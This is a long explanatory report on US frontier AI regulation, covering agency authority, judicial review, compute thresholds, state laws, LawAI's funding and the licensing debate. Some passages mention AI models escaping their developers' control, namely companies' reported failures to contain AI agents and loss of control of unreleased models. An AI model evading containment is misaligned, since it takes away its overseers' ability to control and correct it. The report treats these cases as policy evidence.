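# Legal research on regulating frontier AI in the United States: licensing, agency power, constitutional limits and federal preemption

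## How federal agencies get power over AI companies, and how courts review it

Frontier AI regulation in the United States consists of federal and state rules, most of them recent or only proposed, for companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Congress has not passed a statute on the development of these models. In September 2026, a bipartisan coalition of 26 attorneys general was still asking it to, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). Federal officials have looked to older statutes for authority, presidents have issued executive orders, and three states have passed frontier AI laws.

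Since about 2017, philanthropic funders have paid lawyers to study whether the government could forbid a company to train or release a model without permission, which agencies already have power over developers, what the Constitution rules out, and when federal law displaces state law. The answers depend on a few rules about how American government makes binding law and how courts review it, nearly all of which are older than AI.

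### Why an agency needs a statute

A federal agency, such as the Commerce Department or the Federal Trade Commission, can bind a private company only as far as an act of Congress allows, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to make law. Lawyers call this permission statutory authority. Without it, an agency can still publish guidance, test models that companies submit voluntarily and set terms for what the government buys, but it cannot order a developer to do anything or fine one for refusing.

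A legislature can grant an agency authority in a single sentence. New York's frontier AI law, though a state act, is an example: "The office is hereby authorized to adopt rules and regulations" to implement the law. Under the next sentence of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the office may also consider reporting requirements that the legislature did not list. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets the state's Office of Emergency Services adopt regulations only to designate federal reporting rules that companies can follow instead of the state's. New York's office could probably require a new kind of safety report by writing a rule, while California's would have to go back to the legislature.

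No federal agency has express authority, like that in New York's law, to make rules for frontier developers. The Great American AI Act (GAAIA), a House discussion draft of June 4, 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce adopt rules to implement its frontier provisions, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explained. Until something like it passes, the open question is whether statutes that Congress wrote decades ago, with other industries in mind, apply to AI companies.

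### One rule, from Congress to the Supreme Court

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets out how agencies make rules and how courts review them. A car safety case from the early 1980s shows the process from start to finish, and lawyers still cite it often when they challenge a rule.

In 1966 Congress directed the Secretary of Transportation to issue safety standards for motor vehicles. Under that authority, the department adopted a standard in 1977 requiring carmakers to phase in airbags or automatic seatbelts. The Reagan administration wanted to eliminate the standard, but the APA treats repealing a rule as rulemaking, so the department had to go through that process. It proposed rescission in April 1981, took written comments, held hearings, and in October issued a final rule rescinding the standard. It reasoned that most carmakers would choose automatic belts that drivers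 could easily detach, so the standard might save few lives. Insurance companies sued. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), all nine justices agreed that this reasoning was inadequate, because the department could have required airbags and had not explained why it didn't.

An agency writing a rule for AI companies would normally publish its proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily gazette, and name the statute it relies on. Anyone may then comment, usually for 30 to 60 days. When the agency issues the final rule, it must answer the significant objections, and the rule generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later. The process often lasts a year or more, and a lawsuit can add several more. Agencies may skip the comment stage for nonbinding guidance, for military and foreign affairs functions, and for good cause, such as an emergency. Congress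 has also put export controls largely outside the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs them, is unusually free to act fast.

A court must set aside a rule if it exceeds the agency's statutory authority, is "arbitrary and capricious", violates the Constitution, or was issued without following a required procedure. Suppose the Commerce Department used an old statute to make every large developer publish safety test results before releasing a model. A developer could argue that the statute does not cover AI models. Judges now decide that question themselves, because the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of June 28, 2024 ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

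If the statute did cover AI models, the developer could still challenge the department's reasoning as arbitrary and capricious, the ground on which the insurers won in *State Farm*. Judges are supposed to check whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence, considered the obvious alternatives and explained its choice, not whether the rule is wise. The department would therefore need reasons for its definition of "large" and for demanding results before release rather than after. The developer could also argue that forced publication violates its freedom of speech. It needs to win on only one of these points for the court to rule against the department, and the court then usually voids the rule or sends it back to the agency to fix. The court can also suspend the rule while the case is pending.

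### What a president can do alone

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. It can bind a private company only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president the power to do so. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Truman that power, and the owners got their mills back.

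Within that limit, a president can use executive orders to tell agencies to start a rulemaking, use a neglected power, change what they buy or bring lawsuits. In June 2026 the White House issued an order on testing frontier models for national security and cybersecurity before release. The Future of Privacy Forum described the result as a voluntary framework. Making it compulsory would have required a statute.

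President Trump's earlier order against state AI laws was also limited to instructing federal officials. According to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, the order directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge such laws and the Commerce Department to list the problematic ones. It also threatened some states' grant money. The order did not repeal any state law, and state lawmakers introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025.

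Executive orders are also easy to undo. President Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. A final rule would have stayed in force until an agency repealed it through a new rulemaking, which a court could have rejected, as in *State Farm*.

### Frontier models and the 10^26 line

Rules for frontier AI usually use a compute threshold to define which models they cover. The threshold is a set number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The New York and Illinois laws and the GAAIA draft use the same figure.

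The threshold is 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. A cluster of 25,000 H100s running at 40% of peak performs 10^19 operations a second and reaches the threshold after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, that run costs about $140 million.

Lawyers like such a threshold because a company can tell before it starts training whether the law will apply. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology, when it reviews the definition each year, to consider whether developers can know their status in advance, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A test based on danger does badly on all three criteria. Nobody can measure whether a model would help a novice build a biological weapon until the model exists, and experts may then disagree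 about the result.

Compute is only a proxy for capability. Better training methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, and a small model can learn from the outputs of a large one, so dangerous models may fall below the threshold. California's lawmakers acknowledged in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future. As chips get cheaper, models that are no longer near the frontier also exceed the threshold.

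The wording of SB 53 also leaves gaps. If one company trains a model with slightly less than 10^26 operations and a second company's further training pushes the total past that threshold, the result appears to be a frontier model. It is less clear whether anyone is its "frontier developer", because SB 53 defines that term by the computing that "the person has used".

Drafters have tried to fix the threshold's weaknesses by adding revenue tests. All three states impose their heaviest duties only on a "large frontier developer", one whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The GAAIA draft would exempt any developer with revenue of $50 million or less from all its frontier duties.

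The threshold also has to keep up with the technology. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the definition by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can change it. This process is slow, though it leaves courts little to second-guess. An agency that is allowed to change the threshold itself can respond faster, but it must defend each new number against claims that it is arbitrary.

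### The state laws

States may legislate for the health, safety and welfare of their residents without a grant of power from Congress, unless federal law or the Constitution stops them. Under the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, valid federal law preempts, or displaces, state law that conflicts with it. A valid agency rule can also preempt state law, but an agency that lacks statutory authority cannot. The Constitution also limits states directly, for instance through its protection of speech and through the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine against state laws that burden interstate commerce.

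States have used this freedom heavily. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a working paper from the nonprofit Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), counts over 1,200 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025 and almost 150 that they enacted. Only a few of these laws deal with frontier models.

California's legislature first tried to regulate frontier AI in 2024, when it passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training their largest models and to keep the ability to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. In an analysis of the new bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. It requires large developers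 to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and all frontier developers to report serious safety incidents. The act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

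Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but only after the legislature had agreed to changes. The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, brought the act largely into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But large developers in New York must file a statement of their ownership and contacts and share the cost of the office that oversees them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* noted that this was in neither the California law nor earlier versions of the bill.

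The sponsors of New York's bill had also wanted to require outside audits but later dropped the requirement. Illinois included one in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identified it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The engrossed bill, a version that preceded the final act, starts the yearly audits in 2028.

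| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly |

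None of the three state laws requires developers to get a license, meaning the government's approval before they proceed. New York's comes closest on paper, because a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. But the office has no express power to reject a filing because a model is unsafe, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency of this kind is the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The laws may also reach more of the market than the number of states suggests. Their sponsors estimated that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois.

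Colorado's SB 24-205, from May 2024, required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care against discrimination. The law does not concern frontier models, but what happened to it is relevant here. According to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, the legislature delayed it, Elon Musk sued, and the Justice Department intervened. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026).

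The law never took effect. On May 14 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which drops the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system plays a material part in such a decision, and offer human review if the result goes against them. Those duties begin on January 1, 2027. The state's attorney general must adopt rules by the same date on what companies have to disclose after an adverse decision, according to the official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

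## The Institute for Law and AI and the money behind this research

LawAI, which published Curl and Rozenshtein's count of state AI bills, is probably the largest research group that works only on AI law. It began in 2020 as the Legal Priorities Project, which planned to study AI as one of several subjects. Donors supply nearly all its money. Most of the publicly named donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good.

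### From future generations to AI

The idea for the Legal Priorities Project came out of the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in the fall of 2018. Schuett (2020) announced the organization on August 30, 2020, in *Introducing the Legal Priorities Project*. Christoph Winter, a legal scholar at Harvard and at ITAM, a university in Mexico City, led it. The other founders were Cullen O'Keefe, who worked at OpenAI, Eric Martínez of MIT and Jonas Schuett of Goethe University Frankfurt. By the time of the announcement, Ben Delo, a founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, had given the project two rounds of funding on the advice of Effective Giving, a donor service.

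A research agenda followed in January 2021. In *Legal Priorities Research*, Winter, Schuett and colleagues (2021) distinguished deciding which problems legal researchers should study from studying them, and thought scholars had neglected the first. The Legal Priorities Project chose four areas to start with: AI, synthetic biology, institutional design and priority-setting itself. It also considered space governance and animal law. The common theme was protecting future generations, including by reducing existential risk, the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects, for example through an engineered pandemic.

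The Institute for Law & AI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* explains why the group later turned to AI. After working on subjects from pandemic preparedness to institutional design, the staff decided that AI was the most important legal challenge of the time and that few lawyers were studying it rigorously. The change took time, and in June 2023 Open Philanthropy still described the group as working on both AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy also gave $34,000 for research on lawsuits in South Asia that might advance animal rights, pandemic prevention and AI safety.

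The organization changed its name sometime between the second half of 2023, when one funder still listed it as the Legal Priorities Project, and July 2024, when it was publishing as LawAI, according to the EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI*. It is still Legal Priorities Inc. for tax purposes, and the institute's page on the donation site Every.org gives the same tax number.

### What LawAI does

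In 2022 the Legal Priorities Project had the equivalent of 3.6 full-time researchers, who produced seven peer-reviewed papers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a much larger organization. During 2025 its core staff grew from 20 to 28, and it released more than 30 publications and spent $5.1 million, about 71% of it on staff. It has offices in Washington and in Cambridge, England, where Winter now teaches, and it expects to grow by 50% in each of the next two years.

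The institute has three research teams. The US team studies which powers regulators already have, how the law can use measures of computing power, and how liability and insurance would address AI harms without new legislation. The EU team is writing a commentary on the parts of the European Union's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. The third team, Legal Frontiers, works on ideas that no legislature has taken up yet, mainly "law-following AI", or AI agents designed to refuse illegal orders.

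LawAI also consults for governments, academics and companies. In 2025 it helped state and federal legislatures by drafting model bills and regulations, reviewing proposals and briefing staff on particular legal questions, and Winter advised the European AI Office. Little of this work earns money; LawAI's income from services in 2024 was $151,273, or 1.9% of revenue, according to ProPublica's *Legal Priorities Inc*, which reproduces figures from the group's tax filings.

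Applications for the institute's paid research fellowships rose from 638 in 2024 to 6,089 in 2025, which the institute advertises as a 9.5-fold increase. The summer program received 4,971 of the 2025 applications, nearly eight times as many as the year before. The rest were apparently for a winter program that did not exist in 2024. Two former LawAI research scholars joined the European AI Office in 2025, and other alumni work at AI companies, universities and think tanks.

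The institute takes positions as well as explaining the law. In a 2026 essay, Winter and his colleague Charlie Bullock recommended "radical optionality". They argued that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they would need if AI became much more dangerous. Mackenzie Arnold, who runs the US team, went further after a series of security failures at AI companies in the summer of 2026. In the institute's *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center* (2026), Arnold said voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting with power to investigate.

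### Open Philanthropy's grants for AI law

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has been the largest funder of AI safety work, but its known grants for AI law are modest. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | UCLA School of Law | $1,536,222 | Two fellows for three years, papers and meetings |
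| June 2023 | Legal Priorities Project | $170,000 | General support |
| August 2023 | Legal Priorities Project | $75,000 | Summer research fellowship |
| October 2024 | Vista Institute for AI Policy | $846,265 | Operations and field-building |
| June 2025 | Hebrew University of Jerusalem | about $2,725,000 | Governance of AI Lab |

With the $34,000 for South Asia, these grants total about $5.4 million over eight years. In April 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended more than twice as much, $11,510,081 over two years, for a single general AI policy think tank in Washington, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*.

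The first grant went to a program under two UCLA professors, Edward Parson and Richard Re. Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law* describes the plans for the money but reports no results. The program's public work includes a 2019 article on AI in the courts by Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman, a fellow there. The next year, Solow-Niederman's *Administering Artificial Intelligence* questioned whether a federal agency could regulate AI in the usual way, since private companies control most of the data, expertise and computing power. That objection still applies to every proposal for a new AI regulator. The paper appeared four years before California's legislature passed SB 1047, so the grant funded legal research well before lawmakers needed it.

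The Vista Institute tries to bring more lawyers into the field. It places fellows with law professors, including Noam Kolt and Gabriel Weil, according to the grants database Granted AI. Kolt teaches at the Hebrew University, whose Governance of AI Lab received the largest grant in the table, according to Longterm Wiki (2026). More money may come from Coefficient Giving, whose call for AI governance proposals closed in January 2026 and included legal frameworks for accountability and liability among its topics.

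### Who pays for LawAI

LawAI's revenue in 2024 was $7,852,814, eight times its 2023 revenue.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Largest publicly known source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $156,499 | $50,388 | Ben Delo (amount not public) |
| 2021 | $750,428 | $439,049 | Jaan Tallinn, $265,000 |
| 2022 | $1,458,617 | $1,144,643 | Future Fund, nearly $1.2 million |
| 2023 | $963,314 | $1,116,668 | Open Philanthropy, $170,000 |
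| 2024 | $7,852,814 | $2,055,293 | National Philanthropic Trust, $4,974,689 |

The main early donors are fairly clear. One is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund recommended $265,000 for the project in 2021, $115,000 in 2022 and $103,000 in 2023. It lists nothing for LawAI since then, though it has supported other legal groups, including Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which received at least $840,000 from Tallinn and Moskovitz in the 2026 round.

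The Future Fund gave more than Tallinn. By July 2022 it had provided nearly $1.2 million, according to the EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI*, which would be about four fifths of that year's revenue. The fund was part of the foundation of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and got most of its money from him. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the fund's staff quit, as Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues announced in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*. The Legal Priorities Project lost $153,354 in 2023, but its net assets fell by about $502,000, to $225,945. Returning or writing off a grant could explain the difference, but the filing data don't include a reason.

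The 2024 money rescued the organization and paid for its expansion. LawAI took in almost four times what it spent that year and ended it with $6 million in net assets, more than its 2025 budget. But the main donor is not publicly known. The largest payment, about 63% of the year's revenue, came from the National Philanthropic Trust, according to Grantable's *Legal Priorities Inc*, a list compiled from funders' tax returns. The trust manages donor-advised funds, which let a donor give money, take the tax deduction, and later recommend which charities should receive grants. The trust's tax return lists the grant but not the donor's name. Another $245,000 came through Vanguard Charitable, which works the same way.

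Open Philanthropy may have used this route at least once. In 2023 the trust paid Legal Priorities Inc $34,000, exactly the amount of the South Asia grant. Even if that was the same grant, it is weak evidence about the source of the $5 million, because many donors use the trust. Grantable's list is also incomplete. It omits Open Philanthropy's $170,000 grant, and the funders it names account for only $5.3 million of the $7.7 million in contributions that LawAI reported for 2024.

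Based on the public record, Open Philanthropy is a minor funder of LawAI. Its known grants total $279,000, less than 3% of the $10.9 million in contributions that LawAI received from 2020 to 2024. LawAI could identify its main funder, but in its 2025 report it thanks "foundations and individual donors" without naming any.

### The dispute over donor influence

Critics say that a few rich people with unusual views about AI are paying for the experts whom lawmakers consult. The complaint reached a wide audience in October 2023, when Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico on AI advisers in Washington whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded. His article was mainly about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies, but the objection applies to legal research too. If donors who fear human extinction pay for most of the specialists,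 Congress will hear a lot about catastrophic risk and less about discrimination, surveillance or jobs. It may also hear more about licensing, which the largest AI companies can afford more easily than their smaller competitors. Some critics also suspect a commercial motive, because Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried's FTX all invested in Anthropic, one of those large companies.

Grant records support part of this, showing that Tallinn, who helped pay for LawAI's early research, also paid groups that campaigned for frontier AI laws. In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,621,000 of his money for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of California's SB 1047. In 2025, it recommended $516,000 for Encode and $383,000 for the Secure AI Project, both sponsors of SB 53.

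The field is small, and its organizations share people and funders. Kolt and Weil, the professors who supervise Vista fellows, are both affiliated with LawAI. Two of LawAI's four directors work at the Centre for the Governance of AI and at an Oxford AI governance program, both of which Tallinn funded in 2025. Ketan Ramakrishnan was on the Future Fund's team in 2022 and later wrote LawAI's main article on law-following AI with Winter, O'Keefe and Janna Tay. These ties are not improper and are common in small academic fields, but they make agreement among several of these organizations weaker evidence than it would be if they had separate funders and staff.

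LawAI's supporters also value its influence. Founders Pledge's *Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)*, which recommends the institute to entrepreneurs who want to give money away, praises it for advising lawmakers and notes that people it trained now hold "positions of policy influence". Founders Pledge argues that legislators need this help to write precise AI rules that can survive a court challenge. Critics and supporters largely agree about how the funding works but disagree about whether the people it funds give good advice.

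The best defense of the research is that other lawyers can check it against statutes and cases, which a donor's preferences do not change. LawAI's researchers sign their work and cite their legal sources. If they misread the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives the president powers over industry, a company's lawyers can point out the error, and they will have a strong reason to do so in a lawsuit. This defense is weaker for policy advice such as radical optionality, which depends on forecasts that no court will test.

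LawAI also publishes people who disagree with one another. A working paper on automated compliance was written by two people who say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate, one favoring significant regulation and the other a mostly hands-off approach. They propose that some AI safety rules take effect only once AI has made compliance cheap. In their example, an export rule for dangerous models would begin after the Commerce Department finds that a tool exists that can tell, for $10,000 or less and with error rates of no more than 1%, whether a model is covered. They admit that an administration hostile to regulation could delay that finding indefinitely. LawAI's European commentary sets out the best arguments for rival readings of the law, and its contributors say so when they favor one.

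Other donors fund groups with different views. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on workers, the climate and government, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. Free-market think tanks such as the American Enterprise Institute employ AI policy experts. The industry has far more to spend. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political group launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation.

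The donors fund more than one side. From 2023 to 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $2.5 million from Tallinn and Moskovitz for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. That is about five times what it recommended for the Legal Priorities Project. Tallinn and Moskovitz also gave to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful models.

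These replies answer the charge that donors buy conclusions better than the charge that donors choose the questions. Radical optionality depends on the assumption that there is a real possibility of AI transforming the world within ten years, on the scale of the industrial revolution. Winter and Bullock say that defending this assumption is beyond the scope of their essay. A reader who rejects it has much less reason to want the new legal powers they recommend. The assumption looks stronger in late 2026 than it did when the first donors acted on it, but funding still determined how many lawyers would work from it.

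LawAI could also be more open about who funds it. In 2022 the Legal Priorities Project prepared a private version of its annual report, with confidential updates, for major donors and close collaborators. LawAI calls itself independent of commercial and political influence. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it while the source of most of LawAI's 2024 money is secret.

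## Licensing and other ways to check a model before release

Winter and Bullock's advice to avoid heavy regulation for now is hard to reconcile with one of the oldest proposals in the field, requiring AI developers to get a license. A licensing regime forbids an activity, such as training or releasing a model, until the government permits it. Drug companies and airliner manufacturers work under such regimes. Writers on AI policy sometimes also call registration or government testing "licensing," but those have a much weaker legal effect.

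### One model and six kinds of check

Suppose a company has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the usual threshold, and wants to start selling access on June 1. Its own tests suggest the model might help an amateur make a dangerous virus, though its staff disagree about how much.

A disclosure rule requires the company to publish its safety framework and test results before it releases the model. California's SB 53 mostly works this way. A registration rule also requires the company to file its name and some facts about the model with an agency, but the agency can't refuse the filing on the grounds that the model looks dangerous.

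Government testing lets officials examine the model before its release. In the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, Senator Mark Warner (2026) proposed giving the National Security Agency (NSA) 21 days of access. The company would have to hand over the model by May 11, including its weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a copy. If the NSA's testers confirmed the virus problem, they could send advice. The company could still release the model on June 1 because, as the law firm King & Spalding pointed out, the bill requires neither government approval nor any fix.

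A power to block lets officials stop a release, but they have to act first and be ready to defend their order in court. Licensing requires the company to act first by applying, probably months ahead, and supplying evidence that the model is safe enough. An after-the-fact order comes once the model is on sale and somebody has found a danger.

| Check | Who must act, and when | If the government does nothing |
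|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The company publishes its results by June 1 | The release goes ahead |
| Registration | The company files before June 1 | The release goes ahead |
| Government testing | The company hands over the model by May 11 | The release goes ahead |
| Power to block | Officials issue an order before June 1 | The release goes ahead |
| License | The company applies months earlier, and an agency approves | The company can't release the model |
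| After-the-fact order | Officials issue an order once they find a danger | The model stays on sale |

American drug law has had two different rules for what happens when the regulator does not respond to an application. Under a 1938 act, a company could generally sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. When a manufacturer applied in 1960 to sell thalidomide, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey delayed it by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad. In 1962 Congress replaced the FDA's power to block sales with a licensing system, under which companies had to wait for approval.

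### From an FDA for algorithms to the Senate

The lawyer Andrew Tutt applied the drug comparison to software in a 2017 article, *An FDA for Algorithms*. Tutt proposed a federal agency that would set standards for algorithms and keep the most dangerous ones off the market until their makers had shown in trials that they were safe and effective. The article predates general-purpose chatbots, and its examples included self-driving cars.

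In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke those licenses. That July, Markus Anderljung and more than 20 co-authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies published *Frontier AI Regulation*. One co-author was Cullen O'Keefe, a founder of the Legal Priorities Project. *Frontier AI Regulation* argued that dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, that developers struggle to stop misuse of a model once people have it, and that the capabilities then spread. It called for government to set and enforce safety standards and to get enough information to see what developers were doing. It discussed licensing as one way to enforce the standards, first for releasing a model and perhaps later for training one.

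In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee that heard Altman, went further with a one-page framework. It called for an independent body to license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models. To get a license, a company would need programs for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents. Such a license resembles a bank charter more than a drug approval, because the regulator mainly judges the company. Judging the company is quicker than examining each model, but a well-run company can still build a dangerous model.

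Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a standard history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They defined approval regulation as government licensing of a product based partly on the results of experiments the government requires. They found that frontier AI fits this model badly. A drug is a fixed molecule with a stated use, whereas a developer can keep changing an AI model, and customers can retrain it or connect it to other software. Drug trials produce fairly good estimates of how often known harms occur, but nobody can yet list all the harms AI might cause, let alone estimate the probability of each. A bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it, while an AI failure can spread to people who never used the model. Several companies may also share responsibility for one AI product, which makes it unclear who should apply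 for the license.

Carpenter and Ezell thought regulators might still make approval work by learning from lighter rules and better testing methods. By September 2025 Hawley had moved in that direction. His *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (Hawley, 2025) proposed that the Energy Department run a program to evaluate advanced AI. Companies that didn't comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

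### The case for a license

The argument for licensing has three premises: a frontier model could do more harm than its developer could pay for, the developer can't reliably predict what the model will be able to do, and nobody can take the model back after release. If all three are true, the check has to come before release, and the developer should have to show that the model is safe.

The premise about severe harm rests on a point from the economics of law. Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that lawsuits deter a company only up to what it can pay. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, for an expected harm of $1 billion. A company worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $50 million, a twentieth of the expected harm. It may then rationally release a model that society would want held back.

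The evidence that frontier models can do serious harm is much better than it was in 2023. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the company's Claude Mythos Preview model as proof that frontier models threaten the security of banks and critical infrastructure. LawAI recounted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents that summer. The premise requires only a real chance of severe harm, which has become difficult to deny, even though these incidents were security breaches rather than mass-casualty events and the worst scenarios arguably remain forecasts. A better objection to licensing is that severe harm doesn't by itself require a license, because compulsory insurance or a power to block a release would also put pressure on the company before anyone got hurt.

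Models' unpredictable capabilities are a reason to check them before release, but they also make the check harder. If a developer with full access can't tell what its model will do, a government examiner with a few weeks probably can't either. An examiner also needs an agreed test with a passing score, and there isn't one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that most of what OpenAI's proposed testing regime would need, including thresholds and institutions to do the assessing, did not exist yet. Policymakers would have to build much of it.

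The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July 2026, shows how hard it is to write the standard down. Independent assessors would judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office includes that test but no way to measure the benefits or the risk. To apply it to the imaginary model, an assessor would have to weigh the value of millions of people's everyday use against a small and disputed chance of an epidemic.

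Supporters of licensing can answer that the tests won't exist until somebody requires them. Drug companies run expensive clinical trials because they can't sell the drug otherwise. This is a good argument for compulsory testing but a weaker one for starting with a license. An agency that must decide on licenses before it has a sound test will either approve nearly everything, which gives unsafe models a government endorsement, or refuse models for reasons it can't defend in court.

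Whether a release is irreversible depends on how the company releases the model. If customers use it through the company's own servers, the company can switch it off the same day. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, remove the safeguards and pass it on. The case for a check before release is therefore strongest for open models, but a license would also do the most damage to them, because an open developer can't monitor its users or promise a later fix and so might never satisfy an examiner. Jeremy Howard, a prominent AI researcher, warned in a July 2023 reply to Anderljung and colleagues that such rules would concentrate power in the few companies allowed to work with full models and would keep outside researchers from studying them. A US license also couldn't stop Americans from downloading a foreign model unless the government policed downloads.

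Models can also cause harm before release. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups complained that companies had not been open about losing control of unreleased models (ARI 2026). A check on release would miss those cases. To catch them, the government would have to license training or a company's internal use of its models, which would mean supervising day-to-day research.

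The most obvious drawback of licensing is delay. The FDA aims to review an ordinary new drug in about ten months, longer than many models stay at the frontier. Slow review also delays a model's benefits, such as helping to find and fix security holes before attackers use them. A licensing requirement may also count as a prior restraint on speech, which courts rarely allow.

Critics also expect large companies to capture the regulator. Solow-Niederman warned that officials who depend on a few companies for expertise may come to see safety as those companies do. Licensing also burdens small companies more, because the legal work, testing and waiting don't shrink with the size of the company. Lawmakers can address that burden by exempting smaller companies. The FRONTIER Act would impose its strictest duties only on developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development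 spending over three years. Capture is harder to prevent, because officials would still depend on the large companies for expertise.

On balance, the premises justify mandatory testing and some power to stop a release, particularly of open weights. They don't yet justify a general licensing requirement, mainly because an agency would have no reliable way to decide who should get a license.

### Ways to regulate before the tests exist

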